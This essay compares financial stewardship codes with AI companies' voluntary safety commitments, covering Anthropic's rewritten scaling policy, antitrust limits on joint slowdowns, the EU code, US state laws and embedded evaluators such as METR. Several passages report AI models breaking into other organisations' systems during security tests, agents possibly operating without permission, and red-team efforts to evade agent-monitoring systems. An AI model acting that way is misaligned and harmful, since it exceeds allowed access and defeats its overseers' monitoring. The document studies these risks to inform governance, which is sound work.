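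Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached the thresholds, but politicians had turned toward competitiveness and growth instead. The company thought that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

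Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise, but he had written the 2024 Carnegie paper in favour of if-then commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he would have wanted a "far less ambitious" first version if he had then thought about future changes as he does now. One of his concerns was the pressure the old policy put on the people who judged the models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes a similar point about the incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

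Suppose testers get an unclear result in March. If they decide that the model has crossed the threshold, and nobody has yet invented the required safeguards, the company may have to stop for a year, but if they decide that it hasn't, the launch goes ahead in April. Even honest testers could lean toward the second answer. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. In a note now in its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

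This is a good argument for replacing the old system, but not necessarily with the new one. The rewrite relieves the pressure partly by making less depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let an outside body make that judgment. The policy recommends something like this for the industry as a whole.

Anthropic's other main reason was that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, an argument much like the Frontier Model Forum's. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, also stressed the drawbacks of stopping alone. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

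### A broken promise or an honest revision

Hermle and Leicht deserve some credit for predicting in 2024 that companies would discard policies of this kind once those policies became inconvenient. After the rewrite, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never had the slightest faith in the policy. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reasonably asked where he had called it empty beforehand.

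The prediction doesn't quite fit the policy's first years. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, including systems that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it built better safeguards than it otherwise would have because the policy required them. They took money and effort, but the company describes the cost as reasonable, and it dropped the promise before reaching a level where the cost might not be. It had adjusted smaller rules before. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval from three months to six. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true.

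Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, treats the rewrite as a question of trust. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled asking Anthropic employees about vague earlier promises not to push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, they replied that the scaling policy was different, an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

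Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits rather than assume that any change is bad. He worries that companies will otherwise be afraid to admit mistakes. This is sensible advice for something like the interval between tests, but it works less well for a promise meant to bind the company even when it would rather not be bound. If Anthropic may drop the promise whenever that seems best, outsiders can rely on it only as far as they already trust Anthropic's judgement.

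Anthropic did keep to the letter of the policy. It had always said that it would revise the document with the board's approval, and it published the new text with an explanation, whereas Google and xAI weakened their wording without clear justification. But Anthropic had also considered the problem of reckless competitors in 2023, and had decided then to keep the promise in all but an extreme emergency. By 2026 ordinary competition was enough for it to abandon the promise, so the commitment failed even though Anthropic disclosed the change honestly.

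The failure also says something about who can change a voluntary rule. Britain's shorter stewardship code came from a regulator that had consulted the signatories. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the company's own board approves them. (Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document.)

Companies also influence one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top". Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. If this influence is as strong as he believes, a leading company that weakens its pledge should also make others more likely to weaken theirs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company leading this race also encourages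 others to build more powerful AI faster.

### Would companies slow down together?

Anthropic's argument implies that it would accept stricter limits if everyone else did. Whether other companies would keep such a deal depends on how much they value safety compared with winning.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each earn $10 billion a year if both race and $8 billion if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns $3 billion and its rival earns $14 billion. Slowing down makes the world safer only if both do it, and each company's leaders value that safety as much as an extra $4 billion. A joint slowdown is then worth $12 billion to each, more than the $10 billion from racing. But a company that breaks the deal earns $14 billion, so the deal would need penalties to deter cheating. If the leaders valued safety at $7 billion, keeping the deal would be worth $15 billion, and each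 would only need to be confident that the other was keeping it too.

Amodei's September essay is mostly about that confidence. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-level access, so that others could believe its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but Karpf doesn't think the industry can police itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In a newsletter post on the essay, Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

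Two weeks after the essay, six companies signed the joint commitment on controls and audits at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government took part, and the companies agreed to better checks but apparently not to slow down. That may reflect the president's wishes more than the companies'.

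### The antitrust problem

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could easily count as one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap work would endanger the public.

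On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026). The case seems hard to win on public statements alone, since several executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But it could make companies more careful about what they say. In its policy, Anthropic publicly tells competitors that it will match their safeguards if they are all careful. This helps build trust, but a plaintiff might quote it.

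Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The same Associated Press report says he had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of cooperation. Companies can probably share the results of safety tests or warn each other about a new attack without breaking the law. An agreement on how fast to develop new models is legally much riskier, and a slowdown requires one. Japanese investors had similar worries about acting together until Parliament clarified the law.

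Critics of the companies distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. An antitrust exemption could let a few large companies protect their position, for example by agreeing on standards that smaller rivals can't afford. As long as companies can blame antitrust law for not slowing down, nobody finds out whether they would slow down without it.

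The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts this question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would take little effort and could settle which safety talks are lawful. It would help less with an actual slowdown, because customers could still sue, however regulators read the law. A law that limited every company's pace would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

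### A delay without a promise

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic decided on its own to delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

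Nolan writes that Anthropic delayed training, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. The difference matters because a company that only holds back a release can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to delay models, it delayed one by six weeks. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without binding itself. It also weakens the argument about the cost of stopping alone, at least for short delays. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though investors may have been reacting to rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking. A six-week delay is also a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the 2023 policy, which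 would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, between a sixth and a quarter as long, which roughly indicates how long it thinks it can wait if other companies don't. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, a few days after the six weeks end.

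## The EU code of practice, state laws and outside assessors

Anthropic could give up its promise to pause because it had written the policy itself, judged its own models against it, and needed only its own board's approval to change it. The European Union, three American states and a few outside evaluators have each taken over part of that work. The useful questions about each are who writes the standard, who checks whether a company meets it, and who can penalize a company that doesn't.

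### Who signed the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing in AI to a stewardship code. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk.

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies signed within about three weeks of the code's publication. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that accept the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A few early signatories no longer seem to be listed, but the large developers still are. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

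xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. This is a little surprising, since its own safety framework scored poorly with outside graders. But xAI had objected loudly to the copyright provisions, which may have looked more expensive.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The code's text presents it as guidance on existing duties that adds no new ones, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes, but Kaplan may have had a point in practice. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the Commission, expects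 them to sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way. If that is right, the AI Office will probably measure Meta against the code whether or not Meta signs.

A company that does not sign the EU code has to prove to a regulator that it obeys the law in another way. Refusing is easier under the British stewardship code, where an asset manager that does not commit only has to publish a reason.

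The public can't learn much from a company's place on the list, though. Mistral is on it, but by June 2026 it had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul two years earlier. It may have no model that falls under the safety chapter, or it may have sent the AI Office a framework that nobody else has seen.

### Four jobs inside each company

The safety chapter covers matters that companies tended to leave out of their own frameworks, such as internal audit. Its eighth commitment concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must assign four jobs: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a committee of the board might oversee the risk, the head of research might own it, a chief risk officer might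 monitor how research staff handle it, and an internal auditor might check that all this happens. The company must describe the arrangement in its framework and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

Even a text by outside experts needs interpreting. The Commission's publication focuses mainly on the measure that creates the four jobs, because it was the least clear. It interprets the measure using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule, and ends with a checklist. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted its own framework. A signatory of the EU code can also argue about the wording, but the regulator, and ultimately the courts, will decide whether the company has complied with the law.

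### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the AI Office's new powers: it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

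The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and losing European customers could cost it far more.

The fines are for breaking the Act. A signatory that ignored a measure in the code would not be fined for that alone, but it would lose its easiest way of showing that it had obeyed the law. The Commission can also fine a company that never signed if it breaks the Act, whereas about the worst Britain's FRC can do under its stewardship code is refuse a weak applicant a place on its list of signatories.

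So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about safety duties for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler notes that the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The Commission does not seem to have fined anyone or restricted a model since then. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the rules for older models do not become enforceable until August 2027, as the Commission explained when it received the final code.

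A bigger worry is whether the AI Office can keep up. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report alone is 186 pages long (ai.rud.is, 2026, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). A regulator also can only ask about things it has some reason to suspect. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. 高 reports that Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

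The AI Office has since opened a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful, because an employee can report a missing safety test that no published document would reveal.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws require a large AI company to publish a safety framework but let the company decide most of what it promises in that framework.

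California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies to publish a framework and, as Gallagher notes, to follow it. They also have to protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company may change its framework, but if the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

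New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, says it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Gallagher writes that New York, too, requires companies to follow what they publish.

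Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The first audits are due in 2028.

The fines are tiny next to the money at stake. A company that only just falls under the New York law would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for a first violation. Anthropic was approaching revenue of $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote, and a company of that size earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The fine would hardly deter such a company if breaking its framework let it release a model a day earlier. A violation could also embarrass the company in front of customers or help someone who sues it later, but a company worried mainly about those risks already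 had some reason to keep its promises before there was a law.

The duty to report incidents is probably the stronger part of these laws. A company can easily comply with a framework it has written vaguely, but the legislature decided what counts as an incident and how soon the company must report it.

The state laws may also not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or outside checks.

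### Anthropic's two frameworks

A law that makes companies follow their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher says Anthropic did this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner", with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them.

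Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, made a narrower charge in October. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker alternative of this kind, and that the alternative contains no binding provisions on internal deployments, meaning the company's own use of its models. If he is right, the omission is serious, because Anthropic increasingly uses its models to help build the next ones, and it can use a model this way for months before any customer sees it.

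The difference between a company's voluntary policy and its legal framework can matter. For example, a company might promise in its voluntary policy to test every model for help with biological weapons at least every six months, but promise in its legal framework only to test "at appropriate intervals". If it then went eight months without testing, it would plainly have broken the voluntary policy, but nobody could fine it for that. It would arguably not have broken the legal framework, and an auditor checking against that document would probably pass it.

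Amodei replied to Calvin and, by Mowshowitz's account, defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. That explains why Anthropic would want a looser legal document, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the document is looser. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, when supporting AI regulation was politically risky for the company.

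These two positions are easier to reconcile than Gallagher suggests. A company can want strict rules for everyone without wanting to be the only one bound by them. If Anthropic had put its whole scaling policy under the law, it would have faced fines for breaking detailed promises that its competitors had never made. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

The separate document also mattered little when Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy in February. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, and Anthropic published both anyway. The law would have made a difference only while the old promise was in force, when California could have fined Anthropic for breaking it.

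Gallagher concludes that audits will not fix this, because an auditor can only check a company against an existing standard. The Illinois audits could have this problem in 2028 if they compare each company with its own framework, because the companies with the vaguest frameworks would be the least likely to fail.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Since the autumn, two companies have let outsiders look at much more than their published documents. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*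 (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

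OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a good deal when companies release new models every few months, because a warning about a model is much less useful once its successor is out.

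METR had worked with both companies before. Two 2026 entries in METR's *Updates*, a list of its work, describe three-week attempts to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. (A researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, took part in the OpenAI test.) Both attempts found new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR had run earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment looked at the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission.

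The access has already had one useful side effect. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. METR had not discovered anything itself, but Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had to prepare its records for an outside reader.

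### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with a chain of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third is that if a model were misaligned only in some situations, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

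Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment of that case in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there were one. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

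METR can fairly be said to agree that risk is low, but the reason it is low matters most, because AI models are improving quickly. A bridge should still be safe next year if its engineers calculated the load correctly. If it is safe only because nobody has driven a heavy lorry over it yet, that verdict lasts only until someone does.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed the February edition's claims about AI automating research. It agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a whole field. Anthropic had drawn partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

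The two November documents resulted from the deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR could see that the public couldn't. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly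 two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but most readers would have assumed the figure was further below two. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling in the pace of AI progress as one test for its strictest category of model.

Without that access, nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the difference, but readers still have to take much of the rest on trust. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table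 of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, although it had the right to veto the whole document. It had weaker rights over the text of the November assessment but used them heavily. The October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had also seen a great deal of other private data, so there was far more to remove. Wider access will probably keep producing reports with better-informed conclusions but more gaps in the published evidence.

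Readers accept something similar from financial auditors, who sign an opinion on a company's accounts without publishing the ledgers. But the law sets what those auditors must check and how independent they must be, and a careless auditor can be taken to court, while METR's readers have to rely mostly on its reputation.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

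Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR's reviews since then have been harsher than we might expect from a friendly evaluator. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that a warning threshold might already have been crossed. METR also has more money now, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August.

The point about staffing still holds, because six people can't read 481 million transcripts and have to depend on the company's own tools and staff to point them to the right places. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

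The point about authority is stronger, because if METR concludes that a model has crossed a threshold and Anthropic disagrees, Anthropic's view prevails. Anthropic could also end the arrangement. Doing so would look terrible, which gives METR some protection, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back next year has a reason to soften its criticism. Readers of a published review could not tell whether the evaluator had done this.

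### Combining access with authority

The table sets out who does what under each arrangement.

| | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Independent experts | The AI Office | The Commission, with large fines or limits on sales |
| State laws | Mostly each company | State officials, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The states, with small fines |
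| Embedded evaluators | Mostly each company | The evaluators | Nobody directly |

The EU has the strongest powers and could, at least in Europe, combine them with METR's closest view of the companies without a new law. The AI Office can demand documents from a company, so in principle it could ask Anthropic for the evidence that METR had to leave out, and keep it confidential. That would be a much better use of 36 people than having them start from scratch.

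*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) would go further and put all three jobs in one body, modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate each other under the supervision of a federal agency. Every broker that trades securities has to belong to FINRA, which writes detailed rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. In Thomas's version, Congress would make every frontier AI company join the Frontier Model Forum, and a new agency would have the final say over its rules and penalties. The Forum could suspend a company that released a model before finishing the required tests.

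This would address the complaint Anthropic made when it gave up its promise, because no company would be bound alone. It would also protect members from antitrust claims when they agreed on safety rules.

The proposal's weak point is that member firms would help write their own rules. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while the AI body might have a dozen, each with a seat on the board. Thomas recognizes this danger and wants independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency that is willing to step in. But the proposal would also let minor changes take effect at once, subject to later review by the agency, and its examples of these include updates to testing benchmarks and evaluation protocols. The disputes over Grok and GPT-5.3-Codex were about that kind of detail.

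Gallagher prefers that companies not write the rules and points to accounting, where an independent board writes them under a federal regulator and listed companies can't draft the standards for their own audits. The difficulty in doing this for AI is finding enough people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them.

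## What the finance record predicts and how AI companies compare

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of stewardship codes with AI safety commitments. Researchers looking to other industries for lessons about AI have often chosen ones with more obvious dangers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance among the fields they draw on when writing about risk management. The six predictions in the table are therefore inferred from the finance record and don't appear in any study of either subject.

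These predictions are also weaker than real forecasts, because most of the AI results were in before anyone wrote the predictions down, and two long records will usually share some patterns. "Untested" means that no AI commitment yet has the feature the prediction is about.

| Prediction | In finance | In AI so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many organisations sign when signing is cheap | Japan lists 354 signatories and assesses none of them first | 16 companies signed the White House text and 20 the Seoul text | Supported |
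| Graded texts improve faster than conduct | Britain's top tier tripled within a year | More companies have frameworks, but several revised ones are weaker | Mixed |
| Conduct changes least where it costs business | Japanese trust banks turned against weak chief executives, except at companies they lent to | Companies scored worst on guarding model weights, and several have loosened promises to pause | Supported |
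| Comparable records of single decisions change conduct more than policy statements do | Votes against Japanese directors rose after the code asked investors to publish each vote | Companies do not publish such records in a common form | Untested |
| A gate that refuses applicants raises quality, then draws pressure to relax it | The FRC refused a third of applicants in 2021 and shortened the code for 2026 | No AI commitment has a gate | Untested |
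| Organisations rewrite promises more often than they openly break them | The FRC rewrote its code several times, and few Japanese signatories admit departures | Leading companies rewrite, but others ignored the Seoul deadline | Mixed |

### What it costs to sign

Nearly 300 investors signed the first British code, which required little more than a statement on a website. Companies also risked little by joining the White House and Seoul pledges, because those that fell behind faced few consequences.

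But the ease of signing can't be the whole explanation. The 2020 British code asked for much more, and by 2025 it had about as many signatories as the first code had in 2016. Managers put up with the extra work because clients asked whether they were on the list, and they seem to have decided that staying off it would be worse.

AI companies probably do the same. The EU code is demanding, yet most of the large Western developers signed it, because the AI Act binds them whether they sign or not. The joint commitment of September 2026 has deadlines and outside auditors but no obvious penalty for staying out, and only six companies signed. This is weak evidence, since the White House may not have asked many others. Either way, a long list of signatories is better evidence of the incentives to sign than of how careful the signatories are.

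### Grades that nobody needs

British asset managers improved their stewardship statements within months of learning that the FRC would grade them. Outside groups have also graded AI companies' safety frameworks, but the frameworks have not clearly improved. When Google and xAI revised theirs, their scores from SaferAI fell.

The most likely reason is that the FRC controlled a list that mattered to clients and told each firm what to fix. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute control nothing that an AI company needs. G42 is a partial exception, because the help it got from SaferAI suggests that a grader's advice can improve a company's framework when the company wants that advice. More companies have published frameworks since 2024, but the Seoul deadline explains this better than the grades do.

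Some commitments do seem to go further than the companies' conduct, such as xAI's promise to publish information about risks. But nobody has measured the same companies' conduct over several years, so we can't compare how fast commitments and conduct change. The British evidence is also mixed, since Bonacchi and colleagues found that investors' behaviour probably did respond to the FRC's grades. If large customers began to buy only from AI companies with a B or better, the frameworks would probably improve within a year, and some practices might then improve too.

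### Promises that cost money

Japanese trust banks provide the best evidence in the finance record that business interests limit voluntary codes, because the same bank could treat its borrowers more gently than other companies.

The evidence on AI companies fits the finance record. Under the White House commitments, companies readily described what their models could do but mostly failed to show that they protected the model weights. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because competitors might not. Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same competition by spending less time on safety tests before releases.

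Anthropic provides two exceptions, having paid for its level 3 safeguards and now delayed its next model by six weeks. Both were expensive by ordinary standards but cost far less than an open-ended pause would. None of the studies measured what each promise cost, so the cost estimates are partly guesses made after seeing which promises companies kept.

A better test would copy the Japanese one and compare a company with itself. Suppose a developer usually tests a new model for eight weeks when no rival is close, but for three weeks when a rival has just launched. If its policy and staff are the same in both cases, competition would be the obvious explanation. Outsiders would only need the dates testing began and ended.

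### Records and gates that AI doesn't have

Those dates would be a small version of what Japanese investors now publish about their votes. For every release, a fuller record would give the threshold the company had set beforehand, the test result and its date, and who approved the launch. Such a record would have made clear which model Google's Deep Think ran on.

The closest thing so far to a test of whether exact records change conduct is xAI's limit on how often its models may lie under pressure. After critics noticed that one model exceeded the limit, a later model stayed under it, as we would expect if exact records do change conduct. But one company's results on one test can't settle the question.

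The finance evidence for the prediction about entry checks comes only from Britain, because Japan and Singapore never assessed applicants. Refusing applicants in Britain got many managers to write better reports, but the evidence that they became better stewards is weaker. AI has no similar entry check. The European Commission can investigate a signatory later but doesn't seem to assess companies before listing them. If it started refusing them, the British experience suggests that within a few years it would face complaints about paperwork and a government that wanted growth.

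### Rewriting a promise and ignoring it

AI companies' behavior so far fits what the finance record predicts. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have all loosened some of their safety promises. In the three disputes over whether a company broke its own framework, no company admitted that it had.

But six Seoul signatories had published no framework months after the deadline. By count, ignoring a promise is about as common in AI as rewriting one. Which of the two a company does seems to depend on who wrote the promise. A company can quickly revise its own framework, but it can't revise a text it shares with nineteen others and two governments, so it either complies or says nothing.

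British asset managers couldn't edit their code either, so about 20 of those in the bottom tier left the list instead. Their clients could at least learn something from the departures, whereas Mistral is still on the Seoul list.

### Where AI companies differ from investors

Investors who sign stewardship codes promise to monitor other companies, while AI companies promise to restrain themselves. This should make costly promises even harder for AI companies to keep, because restraint delays their main product, while engagement only adds to a fund manager's expenses. But it also makes their conduct easier to judge, because an AI company can always keep a promise not to release a model. A fund manager who wants a company to replace its chair may fail through no fault of its own, and if the chair does leave, nobody can be sure that the manager caused it.

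There are also hundreds of investors but only a handful of frontier AI companies. Outsiders can study each AI company closely, which should make it harder to hide departures from commitments. Thomas points out that a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of American brokers. But one lax AI company can release its competitors from promises that depend on what everyone else does, whereas one lax fund manager doesn't make the others less careful. A small group should therefore produce fewer secret breaches and more rewritten commitments.

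Dangerous AI abilities are harder to measure than investors' votes. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a standard for airworthy planes, and models change so quickly that a pre-release audit must assess a system that is still changing. This is a reason to expect less from published test results, since two companies could report the same score from tests of very different difficulty. Other facts, such as whether anyone tested a model before launch, are as easy to establish as a vote. Records of these facts should work almost as well in AI as voting records did in Japan.

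The greatest difference is who gets hurt. When a fund manager neglects its job, its clients lose money and can leave, but if an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients harmed may never have been the developer's customers.

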